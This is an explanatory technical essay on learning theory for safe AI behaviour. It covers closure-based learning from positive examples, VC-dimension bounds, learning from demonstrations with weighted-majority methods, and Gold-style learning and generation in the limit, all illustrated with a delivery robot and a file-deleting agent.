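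### Bounds from the VC dimension

The VC dimension applies to both finite and infinite classes. For boxes over d features it is 2d, so it is 4 for the robot. For checklists over 20 features it is 20. It is related to the closure through the minimal spanning sets that Helmbold and colleagues store, which are the smallest groups of examples that give the same closure as the full set. Auer and Ortner, in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, include a proof that if an intersection-closed class has VC dimension v, a minimal spanning set has at most v examples.

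This gives an upper bound on how often the robot will refuse an acceptable trip. Suppose it has seen m acceptable trips and another arrives. All m + 1 trips come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the newest. The newest trip falls outside the closure of the others only if it belongs to every minimal spanning set of the whole group, and at most v trips do. The chance of a refusal is therefore at most v/(m + 1). This bound is 4/6, or 67%, after the five trips in the earlier table, and 5% after 79 trips. For a checklist learner with 20 features, it reaches 5% after 399 examples.

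These are averages over all the samples that the learner might receive, and an unlucky sample could do much worse. Guarantees that hold with confidence 1 − δ need more examples. Here is what three of them require for boxes over 20 measured features, where v = 40 and ε = δ = 0.05:

| Bound | Applies to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ) | Boxes over d features | 5,348 |
| The larger of (16/ε) v ln v and (6/ε) ln(7/δ) | Any intersection-closed class with v of at least 10 | 47,218 |
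| (e/ε)(v + ln(1/δ)) | Intersection-closed classes with "homogeneous spans" | 2,338 |

Auer and Ortner proved the last two. To prove the general one, they remove a minimal spanning set from the examples, then a minimal spanning set of what is left, and so on. If the closure wrongly excludes k examples, all k must lie in the first k sets removed, which hold at most kv examples in total. That leaves few ways for the closure to be wrong, so a large error soon becomes unlikely.

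A class has homogeneous spans if one can assign each group of examples a spanning set of at most v members so that removing one example from the group never removes another from the spanning set. Boxes have this property because the heaviest trip is still the heaviest after the fastest trip is removed from the data. Auer and Ortner say that every interesting intersection-closed class they know of has it, although they construct a class of ten rules that does not.

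For such classes their bound is optimal up to a constant factor, because some classes of VC dimension v need on the order of (1/ε)(v + ln(1/δ)) examples whatever the algorithm. They left open whether the same bound holds for every intersection-closed class. Darnstädt's *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* settled the question with sharp bounds. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) also proves that the closure algorithm is always optimal up to constants, and *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) cites this as the established rate.

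So caution doesn't slow learning here and can even speed it up. Auer and Ortner consider rules that permit at most v acts, and a learner that sees both acceptable and unacceptable examples but always picks one of the largest rules that fit them. This learner needs more examples than the closure algorithm, by a factor that grows like ln(1/ε) when v is large.

### Answering with a rule from outside the class

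The disk agent with two candidate rules fails only because Natarajan's learner has to output a rule from the class, and the closure, "temporary files only", is not in the class. An AI system usually has no reason to accept this restriction, since it can refuse any act on which the rules that fit the examples disagree.

Between 1989 and 1995, Mihály Geréb-Graus, Haim Shvaytser and Jyrki Kivinen extended the theory to learners without the restriction. Let H̄ be the class of all overlaps of finitely many rules from H. They showed that a learner can succeed from positive examples exactly when the VC dimension of H̄ is finite or, for acts with n yes/no features, grows no faster than a power of n. The learner outputs the closure, and the bounds above apply with the VC dimension of H̄ in place of v. For the two disk rules, H̄ adds only "temporary files", and the VC dimension stays at 1.

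*Unlabelled Sample Compression Schemes for Intersection-Closed Classes and Extremal Classes* (2022) shows that, for finitely many acts, H̄ is the smallest intersection-closed class that contains H. One can therefore embed any class in an intersection-closed one, but Helmbold and colleagues warn that this may make the VC dimension much larger. Half-planes are the standard example of this increase.

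### Half-planes

Suppose the designers know that the robot's acceptable trips lie on one side of a straight line on the chart of speed against load, but not where the line is or how steep it is. The candidate rules are all the half-planes, a class with VC dimension 3. This class is easy to learn from labeled examples of both acceptable and unacceptable trips.

With positive examples only, the closure is the overlap of all half-planes that contain the examples. This is their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. If all the examples lie on a circle, their hull is a polygon with the examples as its corners, and it touches the circle only there. Any other point on the circle lies outside the polygon, so some half-plane contains all the examples but not that point, and the cautious learner has to refuse it.

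If acceptable trips are drawn uniformly from the whole circle, a new trip practically never coincides with an old one, so the robot's coverage is still zero after a million examples. If the true half-plane contains the entire circle, every refusal is a false prohibition.

The VC dimension of H̄ confirms this. For any subset of the points on the circle, the polygon with those points as corners contains them and none of the others. Intersections of half-planes can therefore divide any number of points on a circle in every possible way, so embedding the half-planes in an intersection-closed class raises the VC dimension from 3 to infinity.

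A circle is an unfavorable case. If the trips were spread evenly over the disk inside it, the hull of about 560 examples would cover 95% of trips on average. But the theorem requires the learner to succeed for every distribution, and real trips could plausibly lie along a curve. A robot that always drives as fast as its load allows will produce such trips, and if the curve bulges outward, a trip with a new load will lie outside the hull.

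Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, describe the theoretical results as largely negative, since "almost no interesting classes" are learnable. They avoid this limitation by making an assumption about how the data are generated, which in effect gives the learner more information.

### How to spot an unlearnable class

We can test whether a class H will fail in this way by looking for a group of acts such that one rule in H permits them all and, for each act in the group, another rule permits all the others but not that one. Any single act in the group could then be the only one forbidden. Hanneke and colleagues call the size of the largest such group the one-centered star number, and cite a proof that it equals the VC dimension of the smallest intersection-closed class containing H.

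Suppose that for each act in a group, some rule excludes that act and contains all the others. Overlapping these rules can then produce any subset of the group. Conversely, suppose that overlaps of rules can produce every subset of a group. Some overlap then contains every act in the group except, say, act 7. At least one rule in that overlap excludes act 7, and that rule must contain all the other acts in the group.

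| Candidate rules | VC dimension | VC dimension of H̄ | Which acts could be the lone exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes over speed and load | 4 | 4 | Only the extremes |
| Checklists over 20 features | 20 | 20 | Only acts that each break a condition the others meet |
| Half-planes | 3 | Infinite | Any point on a circle |
| Two bands of acceptable speeds | 4 | Infinite | Any speed, since it could lie in the gap between the bands |
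| Every trip outside one forbidden box | 4 | Infinite | Any trip, since the box could be tiny |
| At least one of several conditions holds, 20 features | 20 | Over 500,000 | Any act in a group of over 500,000 |

Allowing for two speed bands instead of one sharply limits what the robot can infer from the examples. If the designers know that the acceptable speeds form a single band, the robot can infer that every speed between the slowest and the fastest trip is acceptable. If they allow for one gap, perhaps because the cart shakes at a certain speed, the gap could be at any speed the robot has not yet tried, so the closure shrinks to the exact speeds in the examples.

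The forbidden box is probably the most important row for safety, because people often state safety rules as a list of what to avoid. For example, a hospital might have one room that the robot must not enter, at an unknown place on the map. The robot's trips to other places never prove that a spot it hasn't visited is allowed. The region has the same shape as in the first row, but the acceptable points are now outside it. *Unlabelled Sample Compression Schemes for Intersection-Closed Classes and Extremal Classes* makes the general point that whether a class is intersection-closed depends on which side counts as membership.

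The last row has the same relation to checklists. A rule of the form "at least one of these 20 conditions holds" forbids only the single combination of features that fails all 20. There are as many such rules as checklists, so the size of the class cannot explain the difference. According to Kearns and colleagues, if a learner can learn A and B separately from positive examples, it can also learn "A and B" from them. This can fail for "A or B", as it does for a rule that allows either of two bands of speeds. Designers can therefore add requirements to a learnable class fairly freely, but they need to be careful with each alternative they add.

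In a 1990 paper, Shvaytser applied a test of this kind to several familiar classes and found that neural networks with a single threshold unit, the majority function, and several types of logical formulas cannot be learned from a reasonable number of positive examples. A single threshold unit permits an act when a weighted sum of the act's features is high enough. It is about the simplest neural network, and it draws the same kind of boundary as a half-plane. Larger networks that can represent the same boundaries can't be learned this way either, because adding candidates can never enlarge the closure.

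### Would a few false permissions help?

Tolerating a small share of false permissions makes no further class learnable if the learner may output any rule. Ben-David and colleagues explain that Geréb-Graus's criterion is for learners that may wrongly permit as well as wrongly forbid. This criterion also requires H̄ to have a finite VC dimension. The examples carry no information about which violations will come up in use, or how often. If a learner of half-planes admits new points on the circle, one of them may be a violation that accounts for half of all the cases it meets.

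If the learner must choose a rule from the class, tolerating a small share of false permissions does help. Natarajan had conjectured that it would not, but Ben-David and colleagues refuted this in 2026 with an example that can easily be adapted to the disk agent. Suppose the candidate rules are "temporary files only", "logs only" and, for every other file on an endless disk, "temporary files, logs and that one file". Once the agent has seen both temporary files and logs, the safe answer is "temporary files and logs", which is not a candidate. The agent can instead choose a candidate that also permits deleting one other file, picked at random from N files. On average this adds at most 1/N to the share of false permissions, which is negligible when N is large.

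Ben-David and colleagues found the general condition for this to work. The class must have a finite VC dimension, and for any examples there must be a limited list of rules consistent with them, of which only a small fraction permit any given act outside the closure. The two-rule disk class fails the second requirement. Each of its rules adds either logs or drafts to the temporary files, so at least half the rules on any list permit the same one of these.

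The random choice would serve the studio poorly, because the agent would meet the error limit by permitting the deletion of one arbitrary file, which could be the finished edit. An agent that is allowed to answer "temporary files and logs" doesn't need to take that risk.

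## How many demonstrations does an AI need to choose an acceptable act?

The delivery robot can't learn to recognize acceptable trips when they lie on a circle and the candidate rules are half-planes, but its job may not require it to. Someone usually hands the robot a parcel, which fixes the load, so it only has to choose one acceptable speed.

Choosing an acceptable act is far easier. Suppose the staff have shown the robot one trip with 2 kg at 1.2 m/s and another with 6 kg at 0.8 m/s. Every half-plane that contains both points also contains the straight line between them, so 4 kg at 1.0 m/s must be acceptable too. The robot can find a speed in this way for any load between the lightest and the heaviest it has seen. If the loads are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the next one falls outside that range is at most 2/(m + 1) after m demonstrations. After 39 demonstrations,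 the robot therefore refuses at most 5% of parcels on average, and it never commits a violation. It still can't tell whether 1.1 m/s would have been acceptable for the 4 kg parcel, but it doesn't need to know that to choose 1.0 m/s.

In the general case, the learner sees m situations, each with one act from K(x), the set of acts permitted in situation x. It must then choose an act in a new situation. Joshi and colleagues measure its error as the probability that this act lies outside K(x) for the new situation. The learner gets no credit for knowing the other permitted acts or for imitating the demonstrator's habits.

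### A simple demonstrator or a simple rule

The learner needs an assumption to say anything about new situations. One option is to assume that the demonstrator is simple, meaning that the technician's way of picking files belongs to a small collection Π of possible behaviors. The learner can then use maximum likelihood, choosing the behavior that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the demonstrations are all correct, the learner's error is at most 6 log(2|Π|/δ)/m with probability 1 − δ. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on prompts paired with expert answers, also maximizes likelihood.

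The other option is to assume that the rule of correctness is simple, meaning that it comes from a small class H, while the demonstrator may choose among the acceptable acts in any way. Joshi and colleagues prefer this assumption because it is weaker when the demonstrations are correct. A small class of behaviors always yields an equally small class of rules, because each behavior can be matched with the rule that permits exactly the acts it sometimes produces. But a small class of rules may not yield a small class of behaviors, because a single rule can be compatible with infinitely many. For example, suppose every answer to every question is correct. A learner then needs no demonstrations to answer correctly, but if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations is enough to predict which answers a particular demonstrator will give to new ones.

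The second assumption also seems more natural for safety. A studio can perhaps write down plausible rules about which files people may delete, but it would struggle to model how each technician chooses among those files.

### How maximum likelihood fails

When only the rule is simple, maximum likelihood can fail badly. The first example from Joshi and colleagues has two acts, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules: a strict rule that permits only act 0 in every situation, and a lax rule that permits both acts. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration shows act 0. A learner that maximizes likelihood over all behaviors allowed by either rule must choose act 0 in the situations it has seen. But the lax rule also allows choosing act 0 in those situations and act 1 everywhere else, and this behavior fits the data perfectly too. If training covered 1% of the situations, a learner that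 settles on this behavior violates the true rule in the other 99%.

An obvious fix is to keep one behavior per rule, the one that picks uniformly at random among the permitted acts. This works in the first example because each observed 0 has probability 1 under the strict rule and 1/2 under the lax rule.

The repair fails in the second example. There is one situation, rule A permits 100 acts, rule B permits 101, and the two rules have only one act in common. Rule B is true, and the demonstrator always shows the common act. The learner wrongly assumes that the demonstrator picks uniformly from the permitted acts, so it gives each demonstration probability 1/100 under A and 1/101 under B, and it picks A. More data makes this worse. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood of A is about 21,000 times that of B. The learner then picks at random among A's 100 acts, 99 of which are violations.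 It could have avoided all of them by repeating the act it was shown.

The two examples show that correct demonstrations and a tiny class of rules are not enough to make fine-tuning safe. They don't prove that fine-tuning fails in practice, because a real fine-tuned model has a different collection of possible behaviors.

### Counting votes, and why it is too slow

Another natural method is to choose the act that the most surviving rules permit. If all the surviving rules permit an act in common, the learner picks such an act, which is certainly acceptable. Otherwise, it may commit a violation.

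When there are two possible acts and exactly one is right in each situation, a learner that follows the majority vote of the remaining rules makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, where |H| is the initial number of rules. Each mistake means that at least half the remaining rules were wrong, and the demonstration eliminates them all. When several acts can be right, a rule that voted for a wrong act may also permit the demonstrated one, in which case the demonstration doesn't eliminate it.

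Joshi and colleagues construct a class in which this happens repeatedly. Suppose an agent meets 500 situations, in each of which it can keep a file or delete it, and the true rule is that it must always keep the file. There are also 1,000 false rules, two for each situation, which permit only deletion in that situation and both acts in all the others. In the first situation, all 1,000 false rules permit deletion, while the true rule and 998 false ones permit keeping, so deletion wins by 1,000 votes to 999. The demonstrator then keeps the file, which refutes only two rules. In the second situation, deletion wins by 998 votes to 997. This pattern continues, and the agent deletes a file it should have kept in all 500 situations.

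### A learner that doubles weights

The remedy is to give every rule a weight, starting at 1, and to choose the act whose supporting rules have the largest total weight. After each demonstration the learner does two things:

- It sets the weight of every rule that forbids the demonstrated act to zero.
- It doubles the weight of every rule that permits the demonstrated act but forbids the act the learner chose.

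It does this without ever finding out whether its own choice was a violation. In the file example the weights develop as follows:

| Situation | Weight for deleting | Weight for keeping | Choice | Weight of the true rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 999 | Delete (violation) | 2 |
| 2 | 998 | 998 | Tie, at worst delete (violation) | 4 |
| 3 | 996 | 998 | Keep | 4 |

From the third situation on, the agent always keeps the file. It commits at most two violations instead of 500.

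The learner chooses the act whose permitting rules have the most total weight, so the rules that permit only the chosen act weigh at least as much as the rules that permit only the demonstrated act. The update sets the first group's weight to zero and doubles the second group's, so the total never rises above its starting value of |H|. The true rule permits every demonstrated act, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner commits a violation. After M violations its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the total. Therefore, in general, M ≤ log₂|H|. With 1,001 rules, the learner commits at most nine violations.

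This counts mistakes along one sequence of demonstrations. To get a learner for new situations, Joshi and colleagues run the method once through the m recorded demonstrations and save the weights at every stage. In each new situation the learner picks one of the m stages at random and answers as it would have answered then. With probability at least 1 − δ, its violation rate is at most

(16 log₂|H| + 12 log₂(2/δ))/m.

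The situations must be independent draws from one distribution, but the demonstrator may choose among the acceptable acts in any way, even in response to what came before. Neither the number of possible acts nor the number of acceptable ones appears in the bound.

By this formula, a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence takes about 11,400 demonstrations for the 3.5 billion checklists over 20 features. The closure learner could recognize 95% of acceptable deletions with only 500 examples, so the closure is the better method for checklists. The newer bound is useful for classes whose rules overlap badly, because it depends only on the number of rules.

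The method isn't practical yet. If a neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters decides which acts are correct, log₂|H| can be as large as 32 billion, and the formula then requires about ten trillion demonstrations. The learner would also have to store a separate weight for every possible setting of the parameters. Joshi and colleagues expect that simplified versions could run on real models, but leave their design open.

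### The violations this allows

The bound limits how often the learner commits violations on average, but it does not give one-sided error, where the learner may refuse needlessly but never commits a violation. In the file example, a cautious agent could refuse unless all surviving rules permit some act in common. In each of the 500 situations, two surviving rules permit only deletion and the true rule permits only keeping, so this agent would refuse the first time it met each one, 500 times in all, and never delete a file wrongly. The agent with weights never refuses, and deletes up to two files it should have kept.

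Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner that relies on such common acts can need a number of demonstrations proportional to |H|, while the weighted learner needs a number proportional to log|H|. The weighted learner needs fewer demonstrations, but only by acting on a guess when the rules disagree.

A low violation rate, like a limit on total error, does not rule out that every violation deletes a finished edit. More demonstrations lower the rate but may not bring it to zero. Choosing the training stage at random adds its own risk, because one answer in a hundred comes from the first hundredth of training, when the learner had been trained on very few demonstrations.

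### When there are infinitely many rules

The bound gives no finite number of demonstrations for an infinite class, because log|H| is infinite. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) allows infinite classes but assumes that at most ℓ acts are acceptable in any situation. It compares demonstrations with "full sets", training data that list every acceptable act in each situation. Its main theorem is that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the overlaps of at most ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full sets. Which classes a cautious learner could recognize also depended on overlaps, but this theorem uses only the overlaps of small groups of rules.

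Their example with three labels shows why the rules themselves aren't enough. Put in terms of the film studio, suppose every file has a left copy and a right copy. To free up space the agent can compress the file, delete the left copy or delete the right copy. There are two kinds of candidate rule:

- A compression rule always permits compressing. It also permits deleting one of the two copies, and which one varies from file to file with no pattern. There is one such rule for every possible assignment.
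- The deletion rule permits deleting either copy of any file and never permits compressing.

The full set of acceptable acts for one file is enough to show the agent which kind of rule is true. After that, it can always compress or always delete the left copy, depending on the rule. A single answer to "may I compress this file?" would also be enough.

Now suppose the technician never compresses a file, but always deletes a copy that both the deletion rule and some compression rule permit. The records therefore fit both kinds of rule. Let the deletion rule be true with probability 1/3 and a compression rule with probability 2/3, with a coin flip for each file deciding which copy people may delete under the compression rule. For a new file, compressing is a violation with probability 1/3. Deleting the left copy is a violation if a compression rule is true and permits deleting only the right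 copy, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Deleting the right copy is equally likely to be a violation. The agent can therefore do no better on a new file than by picking an act at random without any demonstrations. With a million files and 100,000 demonstrations, its average violation rate is still at least 30%.

For each file, the deletion rule and a compression rule both permit exactly one act in common, the one the technician shows. To be safe under both rules, the agent would have to predict that act for new files, which is as hard as predicting a coin flip. The same problem arises whenever a demonstrator shows only acts that several rules all permit, so a learner that succeeds whichever rule is true has to find acts permitted by all of them.

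Groups of ℓ + 1 rules are enough because if a larger group has no act in common in some situation, it contains at most ℓ + 1 rules that also have no act in common. Any one rule in the larger group permits at most ℓ acts, and for each of those acts the group contains another rule that forbids it. Together these are at most ℓ + 1 rules, and they have no act in common.

The first paper's result that every finite class is learnable is consistent with the second paper's example of a class with three acts that isn't. With a million files, the second paper's class has about 2^1,000,000 rules, so log₂|H| is about a million. The first paper's formula then requires some 320 million demonstrations for a violation rate of 5%, far more than there are files. Both results imply that the agent has to see most of the files individually. If the studio could narrow the compression rules down to 1,000 candidates,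 the class would have 1,001 rules, and about 4,500 demonstrations would be enough however many files there were. With so few rules, the agent can apply what it learns from one file to others. Infinite classes aren't guaranteed to be learnable, so the designers have to check their overlaps instead.

### The cost of a lower violation rate

Even when an infinite class passes the test, demonstrations can be an expensive way to learn it. Let ε now stand for the tolerated violation rate. Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed grows at most like ε^(−ℓ), apart from logarithmic factors, and that some classes really do need this many. For their hardest classes, a learner that succeeds with probability 7/8 needs more than the following:

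| Tolerated violation rate | Up to 2 acceptable acts | Up to 3 acceptable acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 244 demonstrations | 7,629 demonstrations |
| 1 in 10,000 | 24,414 demonstrations | 7.6 million demonstrations |

To cut violations by a factor of ten, the learner needs 100 times as many demonstrations when ℓ = 2 and 1,000 times as many when ℓ = 3. With full sets, or with a finite class, it would need only about ten times as many.

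For ℓ = 2, one can picture the classes behind these numbers using a 100-by-100 board, where each square is a situation with two possible acts. On each square, a coin flip selects one acceptable act, which the demonstrator always shows. The other act is also acceptable, unless it is act 1 and the square is in a hidden column, or it is act 2 and the square is in a hidden row. The agent has to guess on squares it hasn't seen. Half its guesses differ from the coin flip, and one in a hundred of those falls on the hidden line for the guessed act, so the agent commits a violation about once in 200 unseen squares.

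That rate is already low, but the demonstrations give no information about where the lines are, so the agent can get well below it only by seeing a large part of the 10,000 squares. With three acts, the board becomes a cube of a million cells with hidden planes instead of lines, and the best rate on unseen cells is still about one in 200. If the training data listed every acceptable act, a few hundred examples would probably reveal the lines or planes.

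The same power of ε appears in the analysis of the learner that achieves the upper bound. This learner keeps a set of plausible rules and uses the demonstrations to make sure that small groups of them nearly always share an acceptable act. Suppose ℓ = 2 and that, in some situation, every act is a violation under at least 1% of the plausible rules. Three rules drawn at random might then conflict, meaning that no act is acceptable under all three, only one time in 10,000. To bring violations down to 1%, the learner therefore has to make such conflicts as rare as one in 10,000, or one in a million for ℓ = 3.

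These are worst cases. Hanneke and colleagues also describe classes of the same dimension for which the number of demonstrations grows only like 1/ε. So a designer who knows only that three acts may be acceptable can't tell how many demonstrations the class will need.

### When the number of acceptable acts has no limit

Many tasks have no natural ℓ. A program, for example, can be written in countless acceptable ways, and a longer program in more ways than a short one. For such tasks, Hanneke and colleagues prove that no dimension of the usual kind, meaning a number determined by finite parts of a class, can separate the learnable classes from the unlearnable ones. The VC dimension is of this kind because it is the largest value found in any finite part.

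The proof divides the situations into infinitely many blocks, with j + 2 possible acts in each situation of block j. Each rule in the class H_j forbids exactly one act in every situation of block j and nothing in other blocks. The forbidden act is act 1 in all but finitely many situations, which can be anywhere in the block. No learner can master H_j because of these exceptions, although an agent that chooses acts at random in block j commits a violation with probability only 1/(j + 2).

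Any class formed by combining a finite part of each H_j is learnable. For any tolerated violation rate, random guessing is good enough in all but finitely many blocks, and the remaining blocks contain only finitely many exceptions to learn. Suppose some dimension were finite for exactly the learnable classes. It would be infinite for every H_j, so one could pick a finite part of each H_j with dimension at least j. The combined class would then have infinite dimension despite being learnable, a contradiction.

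Learning is still possible when ℓ is unlimited. The method with weights can learn every finite class, however many acts are acceptable. But designers lose a general VC-style test of which infinite classes are learnable. A family of measures, one for each level of accuracy, might still provide such a test when each situation has finitely many acceptable acts, but this remains an open question.

### Imperfect demonstrators and several answers

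All of this assumes that the demonstrations are correct and the true rule is in the class. If either assumption fails, more data may not help. Hanneke and colleagues consider a single situation with three acts and three candidate rules, each of which permits a different pair of acts. Suppose that acts 2 and 3 are acceptable two thirds of the time, only act 1 is acceptable the rest of the time, and the demonstrator shows each act equally often. Act 1 is then a violation two thirds of the time, and acts 2 and 3 are each a violation one third of the time. But the demonstrations would look the same if act 2 or act 3 swapped roles with act 1. In at least one of these three cases, the agent's violation rate is therefore 4/9 or more, while the best choice would have a rate of 1/3.

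A more modest goal is to do nearly as well as an imperfect demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues show that their method achieves this for finite classes, but the number of demonstrations may grow like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that a learner limited to one answer can't avoid the 1/ε² growth in general. They also prove that a learner that may offer two or more answers, and is judged by the best of them, can always succeed with a number of demonstrations that grows like 1/ε.

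Their example is a question with two possible answers, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of that accuracy, a learner allowed only one answer has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives more often, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner allowed two answers can give both, so it needs no demonstrations.

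Allowing the learner to give k answers further reduces the number of demonstrations it needs, which then grows with log|H|/log k instead of log|H|, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. Joshi and colleagues showed this for correct demonstrations, and Chakraborty and Ma extend it to arbitrary ones. For 3.5 billion rules, a permitted shortfall of 5% and 95% confidence, their bound gives about 2,100 demonstrations for two answers and about 770 for ten. The gain from larger k can disappear if the same learned behavior has to match the demonstrator under every candidate rule at once, though the number of demonstrations still grows as 1/ε.

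Counting only the best answer makes sense if a technician picks from a list of proposed deletions and can recognize the bad ones. An agent that deletes files on its own has to commit to one act, so it doesn't benefit from generating several proposals. If it carried out all of them, a single bad one would be a violation.

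## What can be guaranteed when the possible acts are unlimited?

New files reach the studio's disk every day, so the list of possible deletions has no end. The last two sections were mostly about how many examples a learner needs when the examples come from one distribution. An older theory, called learning in the limit, assumes no distribution. Examples arrive one at a time, forever and in any order, and every acceptable act appears sooner or later. The learner gives an answer after each example and succeeds if all its answers are right from some point on.

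This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the learner can make any finite number of errors first. It isn't told which answers were wrong, and it may never be able to detect that it has made its last error. In exchange, the theory allows very rich classes of rules. The candidate rules only need to be countable, meaning they can be numbered rule 1, rule 2, rule 3 and so on.

### Gold's obstacle

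E. Mark Gold, who introduced this model in 1967, studied identification, in which the learner has to name the true rule K. Suppose the studio's files are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each finite list of files, there is a candidate rule that permits deleting only the files on that list, and one more candidate permits deleting any file. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) reports that Gold showed no learner can identify every rule in a class that, like this one, contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set.

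*Proof.* Suppose some learner could. We show it file 1 over and over. The true rule might be the list {1}, so the learner must name {1} at some point. When it does, we show it file 2, and then keep repeating files 1 and 2. The true rule might now be {1, 2}, so the learner must eventually name that. We then show it file 3 and continue in the same way. Every file eventually appears, so the true rule is the one that permits everything. But the learner has named a finite list infinitely many times, so it never settles on that rule.

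Without the rule that permits everything, the class would be easy to identify, because the learner could always guess that the permitted files are exactly the ones it has seen. Adding that one rule makes identification impossible. Guessing "everything" early doesn't help, since positive examples can't refute that guess.

The argument also works without finite lists. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) give a version in which every rule permits infinitely many acts. Their acts are the whole numbers, including negative ones, and their candidate rules include "everything from −1 up", "everything from −2 up" and so on, and also "all whole numbers". Each time the learner names a rule with a minimum, the next example falls below it.

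### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which identification is possible. As Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) state it in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, every candidate rule L must permit some finite set T of acts, called a tell-tale set, such that no candidate that permits all of T is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can name L without the risk that the true rule is a proper subset of L. If L is wrong in any other way, an example will eventually refute it.

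The class made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on meets Angluin's condition. The tell-tale set for the multiples of 6 is {6}, because the only candidates that contain 6 are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and each of these contains every multiple of 6. A learner can therefore name the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. If K is the multiples of 6 and the first examples are 24, 18 and 6, the learner names the multiples of 24, then of 18, then of 6, and never changes its answer again. Karbasi and colleagues use this class as an example and remark that nobody can certify systems for it. Their own theorem, described below, shows that this remark is mistaken, because the class meets Angluin's condition.

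Gold's class fails the condition because the rule that permits everything has no tell-tale set. For any finite set of files, the class also contains a smaller rule that permits only those files.

The first section's class of rules that each forbid at most one act fails too. In the studio's case, either no file is protected or exactly one is. Any finite set T leaves out some file, and the rule that protects only that file permits all of T. The agent therefore cannot reliably determine, even in the limit, whether any file is protected.

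### Certifying another system

Karbasi and colleagues prove that, given a countable list of candidates for K and only positive examples, one can certify in the limit that a system's set of acts G lies inside K exactly when one can identify K in the limit.

One direction of the proof is simple. If a learner can identify K, then at step t the certifier compares the first t acts on a list of all acts with the learner's current guess. It rejects the system if any of these acts is in G but not in the guess. The guess is correct from some step on, and the check eventually reaches any violation in G.

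For the other direction, Karbasi and colleagues turn a certifier into a learner. For each candidate rule, the certifier checks a hypothetical system that does everything the rule permits. The learner outputs the first rule on the list that fits the examples and whose system passes. Any rule that forbids something acceptable eventually conflicts with an example, and the certifier eventually rejects any rule that permits too much. The certifier thus supplies the information that positive examples lack, so it can't exist for a class that no learner can identify from those examples alone.

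For example, suppose a cleaning script deletes every file it finds, and the studio may or may not have one protected file. No certifier is guaranteed to eventually give the right verdict on this script in every case. However, the theorem applies to certifiers that must be able to judge any system. If a script deletes only files in the closure, the certifier can pass it immediately and never have to withdraw that verdict.

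Labeled violations make a large difference. Suppose that every possible act eventually appears with a correct label, "acceptable" or "violation". The certifier then passes the system until it sees an act in G labeled as a violation, at which point it rejects the system. Karbasi and colleagues show that this works for every countable class, and the method does not use the list of candidates. A rejection is always correct because the certifier has found an actual violation, but a pass is provisional. If the only violation in G is the ten-millionth act in the stream, the certifier passes a bad system until then. All its errors are false permissions, which are the worse kind of error for safety.

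Karbasi and colleagues wrote about true and false statements by language models. Applying their result to permitted acts requires several assumptions:

- Each act is either acceptable or not, whatever the situation. Their model leaves out prompts, so "delete file 12" would need the same label on every day and for every disk.
- The certifier can find out, for any act, whether the system would do it, and the system doesn't change during the test.
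- The labels are correct, and they eventually cover every violation.

The last of these is the hardest to meet. A person can label a violation from a description, without anyone committing it, but somebody has to think of it first, as with the poisoned burritos. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It shows that negative labels can supply information that positive examples can't, but it doesn't guarantee anything for the finite set of ratings a real developer collects.

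### Producing new acceptable acts

Kleinberg and Mullainathan replaced identification with an easier task they call generation. After each example, the learner outputs an act it hasn't been shown, and from some point on all its outputs must be acceptable. The acts have to be new because the learner could otherwise repeat its examples. Each candidate rule must also permit infinitely many acts, or the learner could run out of new ones. This excludes Gold's finite lists, although *Why Code, Why Now* describes the result as covering some classes of that kind.

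Their main theorem is that generation is possible for every countable list of candidates, including lists for which identification is impossible.

The obvious method is to go down the list and generate from the first rule that fits the examples. It gets stuck if that rule is broader than K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method therefore prefers narrower rules. At step t, it works like this:

1. Take the first t rules on the list and discard those that the examples refute.
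2. Call a surviving rule critical if it lies inside every surviving rule that comes before it on the list.
3. Take the last critical rule and output the first act in it that hasn't been shown.

Suppose the rules on the list are all files, then files numbered with multiples of 2, then multiples of 4, then 8, and so on. Each rule is a subset of the one before it. Let the true rule be the multiples of 2.

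| Step | New example | Last critical rule | Output | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | All files | 1 | No |
| 2 | 16 | Multiples of 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | Multiples of 4 | 12 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | Multiples of 4 | 20 | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | Multiples of 2 | 6 | Yes |

The learner uses the wrong rule at steps 3 and 4, but this does no harm because every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2.

The general proof uses the same idea. The true rule, K, has some position z on the list. Only finitely many rules come before it, and each of these either contains all of K or forbids some act in K. If a rule forbids an act in K, that act eventually appears as an example and refutes the rule. Once all such rules are refuted, every remaining rule before position z contains K, so K is critical. Any critical rule later on the list lies inside K by definition. The last critical rule is therefore K or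 a part of it, so everything the learner outputs from then on is acceptable, even if the learner never finds out what z is.

The violation at step 1 was avoidable. After the first example, the surviving rules were the multiples of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and their overlap, the closure, is the multiples of 8. A cautious learner would have output a number such as 24, knowing it was acceptable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method becomes necessary when the closure contains nothing new, as with the studio that may have one protected file.

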